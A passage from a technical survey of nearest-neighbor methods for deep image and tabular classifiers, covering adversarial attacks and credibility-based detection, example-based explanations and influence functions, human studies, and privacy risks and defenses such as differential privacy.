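The stronger claim was that credibility would expose DkNN's mistakes. On attacked traffic signs, most predictions had credibility below 0.5, and those with high credibility were often right. The softmax head often gave the wrong label a confidence above 0.9 after the one-step and iterative attacks. However, a cutoff of 0.5 would also reject many ordinary images, so without a false-alarm rate the result provides little evidence about detection.

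Papernot and McDaniel also found that, in the lower layers, the neighbors of attacked traffic signs had a wider variety of labels than the neighbors of clean signs. This fits the idea that an attack leaves traces in the lower layers, but it supports step 3 only loosely. If the neighbors there still had the true label, their labels would be as uniform as those of a clean sign's neighbors.

### Attackers who know the method

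Papernot and McDaniel then tested an attack on DkNN, assuming that the attacker has the training set. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images when the limit was 0.1. They argued that most of these successes should not count, because the altered images were either ambiguous or now showed a different digit. They concluded that a pixel limit is a poor way to define a harmless change. Their evidence was a grid of example images that readers can judge by eye, but they did not ask independent viewers to label the images.

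In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and compared the 2018 attack with a stronger one of their own. Without an attack, their version was 98.83% accurate and had an average credibility of 0.66.

| Limit on the change | Accuracy, 2018 attack (%) | Accuracy, 2019 attack (%) | Credibility of errors, 2018 attack | Credibility of errors, 2019 attack |
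|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit of 0.2 | 88.91 | 17.44 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Length of about 3.4 | 50.04 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| No fixed limit, but a penalty on length | 16.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the 2019 attack fooled DkNN on every digit with perturbations averaging 2.16 in length, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.08. The 2018 attack's perturbations averaged 3.46, and it failed on 16% of the digits. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the 2019 attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero.

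The claim that a successful attack must change the meaning of an image was only partly right. When Sitawarin and Wagner limited or penalized the length of the perturbation, some digits became ambiguous, such as a 4 whose top closed so that it resembled a 9. When they instead limited the change to each pixel, the perturbation usually spread thinly over the whole image and did not noticeably alter its meaning.

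### Where the argument fails

Sitawarin and Wagner show the neighbors of an image of a 6 that their attacks made DkNN classify as a 5. In the first of the four layers, the neighbors were generally still sixes. In the later layers most were fives, and in the last layer nearly all were.

Step 5 failed because an attacker doesn't need to match the wrong class at every layer. Suppose all 75 first-layer neighbors of an altered 6 are still sixes, and all 225 neighbors in the other three layers are fives. DkNN predicts 5 by 225 votes to 75. The prediction's nonconformity score is 75, the same as for an ordinary 5 with 75 disagreeing neighbors scattered across the layers. A method that examines each layer separately, like the one by Raghuram and colleagues, would be better able to detect the pattern, though an attacker who knew about the method could adapt.

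Successful attacks had lower credibility than clean digits on average, but the difference was too small for reliable detection. Most of these attacks had a credibility below 0.1, while about 55% of clean digits had a credibility above 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.1, 28% of the adversarial images still passed when each pixel could change by at most 0.2, and 43% passed when the limit was 0.3. Accuracy on clean digits fell to 91.15%, about the drop expected with that cutoff. Sitawarin and Wagner did not try to raise credibility, so an attacker who did could probably get more images past the cutoff. They still consider credibility a better detector than softmax confidence.

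Li and colleagues found even smaller changes that defeat DkNN. Changes with an average length of 1.49 reduced its accuracy on MNIST to about 6%. Their attack also reduced its accuracy to 10% on SVHN and 13% on FashionMNIST. With larger changes, their adversarial digits had an average credibility of 0.46 at a length of 3.0, compared with 0.10 at a length of 3.5 for the 2019 attack with a pixel limit. In one of their tests, a credibility cutoff of 0.5 rejected 71% of the adversarial digits but also 48% of the clean ones.

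### Why weak attacks make neighbor votes look safe

Neighbor votes are hard to attack with gradient-based methods because vote counts change only in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The number of errors is a poor training objective for the same reason. When such an attack fails, the defense may be strong, or the attack may have lacked a useful gradient.

A weak attack can make a neighbor-based classifier look more resistant than it is. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) measured this effect on a single-nearest-neighbor classifier that separates threes from fives using raw pixels. An exact but slow calculation showed that the smallest change that alters the label has an average length of 2.48. The 2019 attack found changes averaging 3.43, and an improved version found changes averaging 2.75. Relying on the 2019 attack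 would therefore overestimate the classifier's resistance by almost 40%.

There is no practical way to calculate exactly how well votes inside a neural network resist attack, so published figures for DkNN are upper bounds on its resistance. Sitawarin and Wagner applied the improved attack to DkNN, to a single-layer version of it, and to a defense by Dubey and colleagues that averages the network's outputs for the nearest training images. All three had looked safer under weaker attacks, but under this one none seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images).

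### Neighbor votes on adversarially trained networks

Neighbor votes can also be used with an adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this combination in their earlier defense, which takes votes from a single layer, and compared it with the same networks using their ordinary output. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on clean images and the average length of the change needed to fool it. A greater length means the classifier is harder to fool.

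| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, network (%) | Accuracy, neighbor vote (%) | Length, network | Length, neighbor vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.78 | 98.70 | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 94.70 | 97.26 | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.99 | 93.01 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.45 | 79.45 | 1.24 | 2.30 |

On MNIST, most of the added resistance came from adversarial training, and the neighbor vote mainly recovered some of the accuracy lost through this training. On CIFAR-10, the vote nearly doubled the length of the perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network but made the ordinary network slightly easier to fool.

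The CIFAR-10 gain is uncertain because the two columns of lengths come from different attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner tested the networks with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the neighbor votes with a version of their 2019 attack, which their later work showed to be far from optimal. They also found that one adversarially trained MNIST network with a neighbor vote seemed very hard to fool until they tried an attack that uses only the predicted labels. This attack found changes with an average length of about 2.0 on the first hundred test images.

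How easily an attacker can move an image to new neighbors depends largely on the underlying network. Sitawarin and Wagner estimated how much a tiny change to the pixels can grow by the third layer of the MNIST networks. The factor was about 26 in the ordinary network and 1.8 in the adversarially trained one. It was 38 in a network trained to separate the classes with the soft nearest neighbor loss. A neighbor vote on that network was easier to fool than one on the ordinary network (1.71 against 2.11). These estimates are only a rough guide, since one network with a factor of 2.1 was no harder to fool than the ordinary one.

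Wang and colleagues stored the training images along with adversarial copies of them and counted both in the vote. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.03).

| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.24 | 0.06 |
| DkNN on the ordinary network | 91.78 | 0.06 |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56 | 31.62 |
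| Neighbor vote on that network, original images only | 79.90 | 46.66 |
| Neighbor vote on that network, original and adversarial images | 78.44 | 50.48 |

DkNN gave no protection here, even though the attack targeted the network's output, not the vote. This version used only two late convolutional layers, so it lacked the votes from early layers, which were the hardest to change in Sitawarin and Wagner's example. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, and the stored adversarial images added less than four points.

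The 19-point gain over the adversarially trained network alone has the same weakness as the 2018 results. The attack used ten steps to raise the network's own loss, so the vote may have done better just because the attack was not designed to fool it. The combined method also misclassified 7 more clean images in every 100.

### A guarantee for the nearest neighbor

A mathematical bound avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. Suppose a classifier uses only the single nearest example, and an image lies at distance 3 from the nearest example of its own class and 5 from the nearest example of any other. Moving the image by a length of $d$ can increase the first distance by at most $d$ and reduce the second by at most $d$. The label therefore can't change unless $d$ is at least half the gap:

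$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{5-3}{2} = 1$$

The same bound applies to a layer's representations if the network never increases the distance between two inputs, because a change to the pixels then can't be larger at that layer. Sitawarin and Wagner trained such a network on MNIST. The classifier using its first layer was 97.01% accurate. The bound guaranteed that changes shorter than 0.5 could not alter the label for 80% of test images, and that changes shorter than 1 could not for 36%. The changes their attack found averaged 1.82 in length and the bound averaged 0.86, so the average length of the smallest change that alters a label lies between the two.

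Deeper layers gave weaker guarantees. At the narrowest layer, the bound covered only 27% of images for input changes of length less than 0.5, because the network had also shrunk the distances between classes. The proof applies only to $k = 1$, and Sitawarin and Wagner leave larger values of $k$ to later work.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use DkNN to screen for attacks. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) applies it to a network that chooses the direction of a radio beam. The softmax head misclassified more than 70% of the adversarial inputs with confidence above 0.9, while DkNN gave adversarial inputs low credibility. The paper reports that robustness improved 8.5 times with a credibility cutoff of 0.2 and 3 times with a cutoff of 0.4. These gains would be evidence against the 2019 findings only if the attacker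 knew about DkNN and targeted its votes.

Other recent work still looks for signs of an attack between layers, but without using neighbors. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, object to the memory and computation needed to store and search reference examples. They also mistakenly list DkNN among the methods that need adversarial training data, although it calibrates on ordinary images.

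Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered copies of them, layer by layer, in 12 combinations of dataset and network. In 87.5% of the attacked pairs, but only 3.6% of the pairs with harmless alterations, the difference between the two copies grew at some layer by more than harmless alterations would normally cause. The largest single jump accounted for about 70% of the total growth on average. These results support the view that a few layers cause most of the damage, but a deployed system has no clean copy to compare with.

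Their detector therefore checks for inconsistencies within a single input. Small added networks, trained only on ordinary images, reconstruct the middle layers from the last one, and a large error in a few layers counts as a warning. The detector combines this with a test of how stable the output is when the image changes slightly. Yun and colleagues report strong detection of standard attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with much less computation than methods that search a reference set. They also test the detector against attackers who know how it works. They set the alarm threshold by ranking the scores of held-out ordinary images, much as DkNN does with its calibration set.

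## Whether the nearest examples explain the decision

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed using the nearest training examples to explain a prediction. Their main example is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. Stock and Cissé had reported that a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels it "basketball", and had taken this as a sign of bias related to skin color. Papernot and McDaniel repeated the test and looked up the ten nearest training images. Seven showed Black basketball players and three showed white ones, often with a ball in the air similar in color to the football. They conjectured that the ball contributed to the label. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images all showed white tennis players on grass.

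Cropping the photograph tested a hypothesis drawn from the neighbors. The network evidently needs something in the removed part to predict "basketball". This is most likely the football, though the crop also removed some of the background. Skin color and clothing were the same in both versions, so the comparison can't measure their effect. For example, the network might predict "basketball" only if the picture has both a ball and a dark-skinned player. Testing that requires edited photographs that keep the ball but change the skin color. The shirt and the lawn need the same kind of test.

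The neighbors don't show whether skin color influenced the prediction either. Papernot and McDaniel searched only the last hidden layer and only training images of the predicted class, unlike in DkNN's vote, so the list partly reflects who appears in ImageNet's basketball pictures. If half of those pictures showed Black players, ten random ones would include seven or more Black players 17% of the time. They don't give the actual share. The tennis players were all white, although the man in the photograph was the same, which also suggests that the class affected the list more than his skin color did. Papernot and McDaniel describe the ball as an alternative, perhaps complementary, explanation to the bias that Stock and Cissé identified.

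### Use, similarity and cause

Someone who shows a list of neighbors may be making any of three claims. The examples may enter the calculation of the prediction, the network may represent them much as it represents the new input, or training on them may have caused the network to predict as it does. Which claims hold depends on the classifier:

| Claim | DWAC | DkNN | Softmax network shown with neighbors |
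|---|---|---|---|
| The examples enter the calculation | Yes, with known weights | Yes, as votes | No |
| The network represents them like the input | Yes, in the last layer | Yes, at the layer searched | Yes, at the layer searched |
| Training on them caused the prediction | Not shown by the list | Not shown by the list | Not shown by the list |

A DWAC computes its prediction from the full list of weights, so a short list shows only part of the calculation and sometimes favors a different label. In DkNN, each neighbor votes, but an MNIST digit receives 300 votes, so ten images from one layer are a small sample. A softmax network doesn't use stored examples to make predictions, so deleting the training set after training wouldn't change them. Card and colleagues therefore call neighbors "only an approximation" of how such a network decides.

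All three classifiers search for the training examples most similar to the input, but even the nearest may be far away. Showing that an example caused the decision is harder, because training on it changes weights that affect every input, including inputs that look nothing like it. Deleting the example from a DWAC's store does not undo this effect. Showing cause requires comparing the network with another trained without the example.

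### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define an example's influence by this comparison. Retraining once for every training example would take far too long, so they estimate the result with a method from statistics. They imagine giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight in the training loss and calculate how fast the loss on a test example would change:

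$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ measure how each example's loss changes with the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing one of the $n$ training examples changes its weight in the average loss by $-1/n$, so the estimated change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

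For logistic regression with two classes, the influence formula contains a product of the training and test inputs, as a similarity measure does, but multiplies it by the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. Suppose two training images are equally similar to a test image, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.60 for the other. A neighbor list would rank them equally, but the second has 40 times the influence (0.40 against 0.01). The matrix $H^{-1}$ also adjusts the product, so that an example counts for more if few others constrain the weights in the same direction. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell ones from sevens, some training sevens made it less likely to recognize a test seven.

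Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 images per class: a support vector machine whose similarity measure depends on pixel distance, and Inception, a large network with only its last layer trained for this task. For a fish that both classified correctly, the support vector machine behaved like a soft neighbor vote, in which nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly harmed. In Inception, images of either animal could help or harm, and some of the most helpful were dogs, which a list of the nearest fish would omit. It is plausible that dogs would help, because a softmax boundary depends on the examples on both sides of it. However, Koh and Liang plotted influence against pixel distance, so the result doesn't show how influence relates to distance in the network's own representation.

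In another test, they knew the cause of the model's errors in advance. They trained logistic regression to predict hospital readmission from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

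Influence estimates are much less reliable for deep networks. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression, and had a correlation of 0.86 with it for a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also finds good agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for networks with several layers. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) finds that on ImageNet even actual retraining without an example gives noisy results, partly because of how training converges. A neighbor list contains several examples, and Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can change the weights too much for the usual estimate to be accurate.

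A direct test would be to remove a prediction's neighbors from the training set, retrain the network several times from different starting weights, and compare the results with those from removing random examples of the same class. This is practical for small networks but takes a lot of compute for large ones.

### Tests of similarity-based explanations

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, ask for less than proof of cause. They set three minimum requirements for any measure that selects a training example to explain a prediction:

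1. The ranking of training examples should change if random weights replace the trained ones, because otherwise it doesn't depend on what the network learned.
2. The top-ranked example should belong to the predicted class, so that a dog doesn't appear as support for "cat".
3. The top-ranked example should belong to the same subclass as the input. To test this, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merge the original classes into two, train on the merged labels, and check whether the top example for a cat is another cat and not, say, a frog from the same merged class.

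The tests used logistic regression and neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. Each test was repeated ten times with 500 test inputs. The table shows the average share of inputs that passed the class and subclass tests.

| Measure | Depends on training | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
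| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | No | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

When Hanawa and colleagues computed similarity from all hidden layers, trained and random networks ranked the training examples in much the same order on some datasets, so the similarities partly reflected the inputs themselves. This suggests that the neighbors DkNN finds in early layers reflect little of what the network learned, though the finding may not carry over exactly, because DkNN searches each layer separately and Hanawa and colleagues joined all the layers into one vector. The last layer passed the comparison with random networks but kept less detail about subclasses, as one would expect if training makes a class's examples nearly interchangeable there.

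Influence functions did badly on the class test because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many different inputs. Their estimates of cause may still have been right, since a training image of a dog may have helped the network recognize a fish. Hanawa and colleagues use the class and subclass tests to measure plausibility, on the grounds that people who notice an apparent error tend to stop relying on a system. They use only the random-weights test to measure faithfulness.

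The gradient measure's class score is near-perfect partly because each gradient depends on the example's label. In a linear model, one factor in the measure is the cosine between two vectors of prediction errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the errors are (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). This vector has a cosine of 1.00 with the errors for a training cat with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and −0.83 with those for a training dog with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Hanawa and colleagues found that this factor alone did no better than chance on subclasses, so the rest of the gradient must be what distinguishes them. Later work on tracing predictions to training data still uses both tests, for instance *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024).

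### The features behind the similarity

A list of neighbors doesn't show which features made the examples close. Card and colleagues acknowledge this for DWAC, even though its weights are exact. In their Stack Overflow data, the closest questions to one about Drupal, a website system, also mention Drupal, so a reader can guess why they are close. For the title "save data from editable division", the closest questions include "Pass data from workspace to a function". The shared feature could be the word "data", the sentence pattern or something a reader wouldn't notice. Other text neighbors have no similarity that people can interpret. In the basketball case, the neighbors shared the ball, the arm positions and the light clothing with the test photograph, and the list didn't show which of these mattered.

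### Studies with people

Card and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people benefit from such lists. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this on images classified by a ResNet-34. Participants saw a picture, the network's label and its softmax confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The analysis covers 161 people who judged ImageNet pictures and 159 who judged dog breeds, with 30 decisions each. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

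| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbors than with GradCAM or the map that ignores the classifier, but on dog breeds they did significantly worse with neighbors than with confidence alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbors help when the classes look clearly different. If the network labels a bee eater as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks. But most people can't tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog, so the neighbors seem to confirm the wrong label.

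The results also depend on the mix of pictures. The network was wrong on two-thirds of them, because a third were ordinary mistakes and another third were adversarial images. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered pictures in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. On dog breeds, people with neighbors reached 82.88%. An automatic rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold reached 81.14%, which was better than every other group. Explanations generally made people accept more labels, which helps when the network is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong.

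These scores measure how well people judge a label rather than how well they understand the network. The heat map that ignores the classifier worked about as well as GradCAM, so an explanation can score as well on this test without describing the model. All participants also saw a definition and three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so the gain on ImageNet came from more than knowing what the class looks like. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet study with 11 machine learning researchers, who averaged 76.67% with neighbors and 68.00% with GradCAM, but groups of six and five people are too small for firm conclusions.

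More recent work also finds that explanations can increase reliance without improving judgment. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, concludes that explanations by example often made people rely more on a system's predictions, even when these were wrong. Other kinds of explanation can have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) analyzes 6,255 decisions and finds that people followed predictions more often when they came with a neutral written explanation than when they were shown alone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models in place of human participants and gives them an income prediction with its two nearest training examples. Each example includes its recorded and predicted labels, so a participant could notice if the system had misclassified a similar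 case. Whether the models' answers reveal anything about people depends on how closely they match those of human participants.

Results in medicine are more favorable but come from small studies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found the most consistently positive results for example-based methods, across 11 studies. That category is broad, and the strongest study, with 118 participants, tested artificially generated images rather than neighbors. One study of 16 readers did use similar cases and found better accuracy, especially among specialists, with no sign of complacency. Another, with ten participants, presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped readers judge when to trust the system. A neighbor display could also show evidence for and against a label by adding the nearest examples of the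 runner-up label.

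## Privacy risks of showing training examples

When a hospital explains a diagnosis by showing similar earlier cases, it shows one patient's records to the people treating another. Removing the earlier patient's name may not be enough to hide their identity. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, cite researchers who say they can re-identify patients from brain scans and chest X-rays.

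Direct disclosure of this kind is the most obvious risk, but there are two others. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, say, every record comes from an HIV clinic. Reconstruction means collecting the training set bit by bit through many queries. According to *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019), the UK's data protection regulator names membership inference as a threat in its 2020 draft guidance on auditing AI.

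### Explanations that return training records

Shokri and colleagues tested a system that explains each prediction by returning the most influential training records. They trained logistic regression on income data, hospital records, and images of dogs and fish, and measured each record's influence by retraining the model without it. Their results do not cover neighbor search.

The table gives the percentage of training records that appeared in their own explanations when the system was queried with them. An attacker who already has someone's record can run the same query, and a match proves that the record was in the training set.

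| Dataset | Training records | 1 record returned | 5 returned | 10 returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 2,000 | 10 | 21 | 28 |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 33 | 63 | 75 |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16 | 24 | 28 |

Neighbor search is more vulnerable to this test. A stored record is at distance 0 from an identical query, so it is always among the nearest neighbors, and the first column would be close to 100% on any dataset without many duplicates. Hiding exact matches gives little protection, because the attacker can change one pixel and still get the record back.

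### Outliers and small groups

Unusual records were generally easier to reveal. The table shows the percentage revealed when the system returned five records.

| Dataset | Group | Share of the data | Group revealed | Whole dataset revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | Birds | 0.6% | 84 | 24 |
| Hospital | Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 100 | 63 |
| Hospital | Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70 | 63 |
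| Adult Income | Asian or Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40 | 21 |
| Adult Income | Black people | 10% | 16 | 21 |
| Adult Income | People under 20 | 5% | 1 | 21 |

The last two rows show that belonging to a minority is not enough to make a record influential. Only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in any training set. The model could therefore predict the whole group's income from age, and no single young person's record had much influence. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Some groups are very small, with about four children in each training set of 2,000.

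Neighbor search returns any stored record when queried with that record, so small groups would be exposed in a different way. Patients with a rare condition will probably share the same few neighbors, so those records would appear repeatedly. Some records might also appear for nearly every query, as a few training images did in the middle layers of the ResNet-152.

### Reconstructing the training set

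To recover the training set, Shokri and colleagues used queries that a given record does not influence. In logistic regression, these queries form a flat surface. After recovering a record, the attacker works out its surface and chooses the next query from it, so the system returns a different record. Each recovered record removes one dimension from the space of remaining queries, so the attack can recover at most about as many records as the data have features.

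| Dataset | Features | Training records | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 99.4% |
| Adult Income | 104 | 2,000 | 91.5 | 4.6% |
| Hospital | 127 | 2,000 | 81.1 | 4.0% |

The attack on the images used the 2,048 features that a pretrained network computes for each image, not the pixels. It needed the influence values as well as the records. It made one query per feature for each recovered record, about 3.7 million in total, which a limit on queries per user would prevent.

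This attack depends on the formula for logistic regression and does not carry over directly to neighbor search. However, neighbor search can expose records that influence-based explanations do not. On the income data, 1,568 of the 2,000 records appeared in no training record's influence-based explanation, not even their own. Neighbor search can retrieve any stored record if the query is close enough to it.

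The attacker still has to find such queries. When Shokri and colleagues sent 1,000 random queries and received ten records for each, they recovered less than 2% of the dog and fish images, because the system kept returning the images that looked most like noise. Queries drawn from the same source as the training data recovered far more, and routine use in a hospital supplies queries of this kind.

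### Weights and labels without the records

When the training data is private, Card and colleagues suggest showing only the weights and labels of the training examples. The user can then no longer compare the input with those examples, but can still judge how unusual it is.

The weights alone can reveal whether a record is in the training set. DWAC's weight is $\exp(-\|h-h_i\|^2)$, so a query identical to a stored record gives that record a weight of exactly 1. Showing the record's label may be worse, because someone who knows a person's age, job and education but not their income could submit those details and read the income group beside the weight of 1.

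Rounding the weights would protect typical people better than unusual ones. The 31-year-old man in Card and colleagues' income data has five neighbors with weights of 0.999. Rounded to two decimals, these would all be 1.00, so an attacker couldn't tell whether his own record was stored. The 30-year-old woman with the unusual capital gains has a nearest neighbor with a weight of 0.883. If her own record were stored, the top weight would be 1.00, so an attacker could still tell the difference after rounding.

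An attacker can also compute distances from the weights, since the squared distance is $-\ln w$. If representations have ten numbers, an attacker who knows the network could work out a stored example's representation from its distances to 11 suitable queries. Recovering the original record from that representation may be hard.

Allowing users to add records creates another risk. *Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) considers someone who can add records and send queries. They add a made-up record at a known distance from a query and check whether the output changes. If it does, the new record has displaced the k-th neighbor, so it must be closer to the query than that neighbor. Repeating this with records at other distances narrows down the k-th neighbor's distance. The paper concludes that no implementation of exact nearest-neighbor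 search can be secure against such a person.

### Credibility or highlighted features alone

Credibility reveals much less than a list of weights. In DWAC, it depends on the total weight of the predicted label, and a stored copy of the query adds 1 to that total. If the total is already 5,000, the extra 1 hardly changes its rank among the calibration examples. For an outlier, the copy might raise the total from 0.01 to 1.01, but credibility changes only if some calibration examples have totals between those values. In DkNN's MNIST network, a stored copy changes at most 4 of the 300 votes.

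Credibility scores could also reveal which records a network was trained on. Networks usually have a lower loss on their training records than on new ones, and Shokri and colleagues describe attacks that use this difference. A network that fits its training data closely would probably also give those records higher credibility, though Shokri and colleagues did not test this. A system could reduce this leak by showing a warning when credibility is below a threshold, instead of the exact value.

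Explanations that highlight parts of the input don't show any training records, but they can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. In Shokri and colleagues' tests, an attacker could often identify training records from how much gradient-based importance values varied across features. The same attack did no better than guessing on LIME and SmoothGrad, which query the model with altered inputs. Shokri and colleagues think the attack's failure may reflect a weakness of those methods, because the altered inputs are unlike the data the model learned from.

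### Adding noise to the votes

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a system outputs. A randomized method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $E$:

$$P[M(X)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(X')\in E]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, replacing a record can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 2.7. Many practical methods also add a tiny probability, $\delta$, to this bound.

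Replacing one stored record can swap one neighbor for another. This moves at most one vote from one label to another, so a layer's vote counts change by at most 2 in total. If votes are pooled from $L$ layers, the change can reach $2L$. The Laplace method adds noise to each label's count, with a scale equal to this maximum change divided by $\varepsilon$. For one layer at $\varepsilon = 1$, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.8, which is small compared with $k=75$ votes.

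Every answer uses up part of the privacy budget. By the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values of successive queries add up, so a total budget of 1 split evenly over 100 queries leaves $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for each. The table shows how often noise would make the less popular of two labels win.

| Queries sharing a total ε of 1 | Noise scale | Wrong winner, 75 votes to 0 | Wrong winner, 45 votes to 30 |
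|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 3% | 32% |
| 100 | 200 | 41% | 48% |

Pooling layers doesn't help. With four layers, there are four times as many votes, but the noise scale is also four times as large.

The bound of 2 assumes an exact search, so Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, compare each query with every stored record and leave faster approximate searches to future work. DkNN's original search uses hash functions that depend on the stored data, so replacing one record could change which other records it finds.

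The guarantee also covers only the vote. If the network was trained on the private records, replacing one of them would have changed its weights, and therefore every representation and possibly many neighbors. The noise added to the votes doesn't account for this.

### Private neighbor votes in practice

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Private-kNN*, avoid the training problem by learning representations without using the private images directly. They start with a standard image descriptor that requires no training, then do the following:

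1. For each unlabeled public image, draw a random sample of the private images and find the $k$ nearest ones.
2. Add noise to the top vote count and discard the public image if the result is below about 60% of $k$.
3. Label the remaining images by a second noisy vote, using a new random sample.
4. Train a "student" network on the public images and use its representations to repeat the process.

Sampling uses less of the privacy budget because a record outside the sample can't affect the answer. The student model can then process any number of queries without further privacy loss.

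| Dataset | Public images labeled | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 735 | 0.47 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 2,939 | 0.49 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,877 | 2.92 | 70.8 | 80.5 |

The loss is about one point or less on digits but almost ten points on CIFAR-10, even with weaker privacy. The user also can't see the private neighbors as an explanation, though the system could show the nearest public images instead.

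Later methods give each record its own privacy budget and stop using the record once that budget runs out. *"Private Prediction Strikes Back!" Private Kernelized Nearest Neighbors with Individual Rényi Filter* (2023) reports higher accuracy than Private-kNN on four image and text tasks, for $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 2.0. Common queries use little privacy budget because many stored records resemble them. Rare queries probably use up the budgets of the few similar records sooner, in which case small groups would lose useful neighbors first.

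Koskela and colleagues apply individual privacy budgets to language models that retrieve stored examples for their prompts. In their classification tests, the system finds the 40 nearest records, divides them among ten prompts and takes a noisy vote of the ten answers. Each record contributes to only one query. Retrieving the nearest records worked better than choosing examples at random. However, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 10, equal to the number of votes, and accuracy on one of the two datasets fell as $\varepsilon$ approached 0.5.

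A proof gives the most information that can leak, and attacks can test how much leaks in practice. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) tests Private-kNN with attacks such as adding a mislabeled record and querying it repeatedly. The tests use $k=200$ neighbors and noise with a standard deviation of 20 for text and 30 for images.

### Anonymized and synthetic cases

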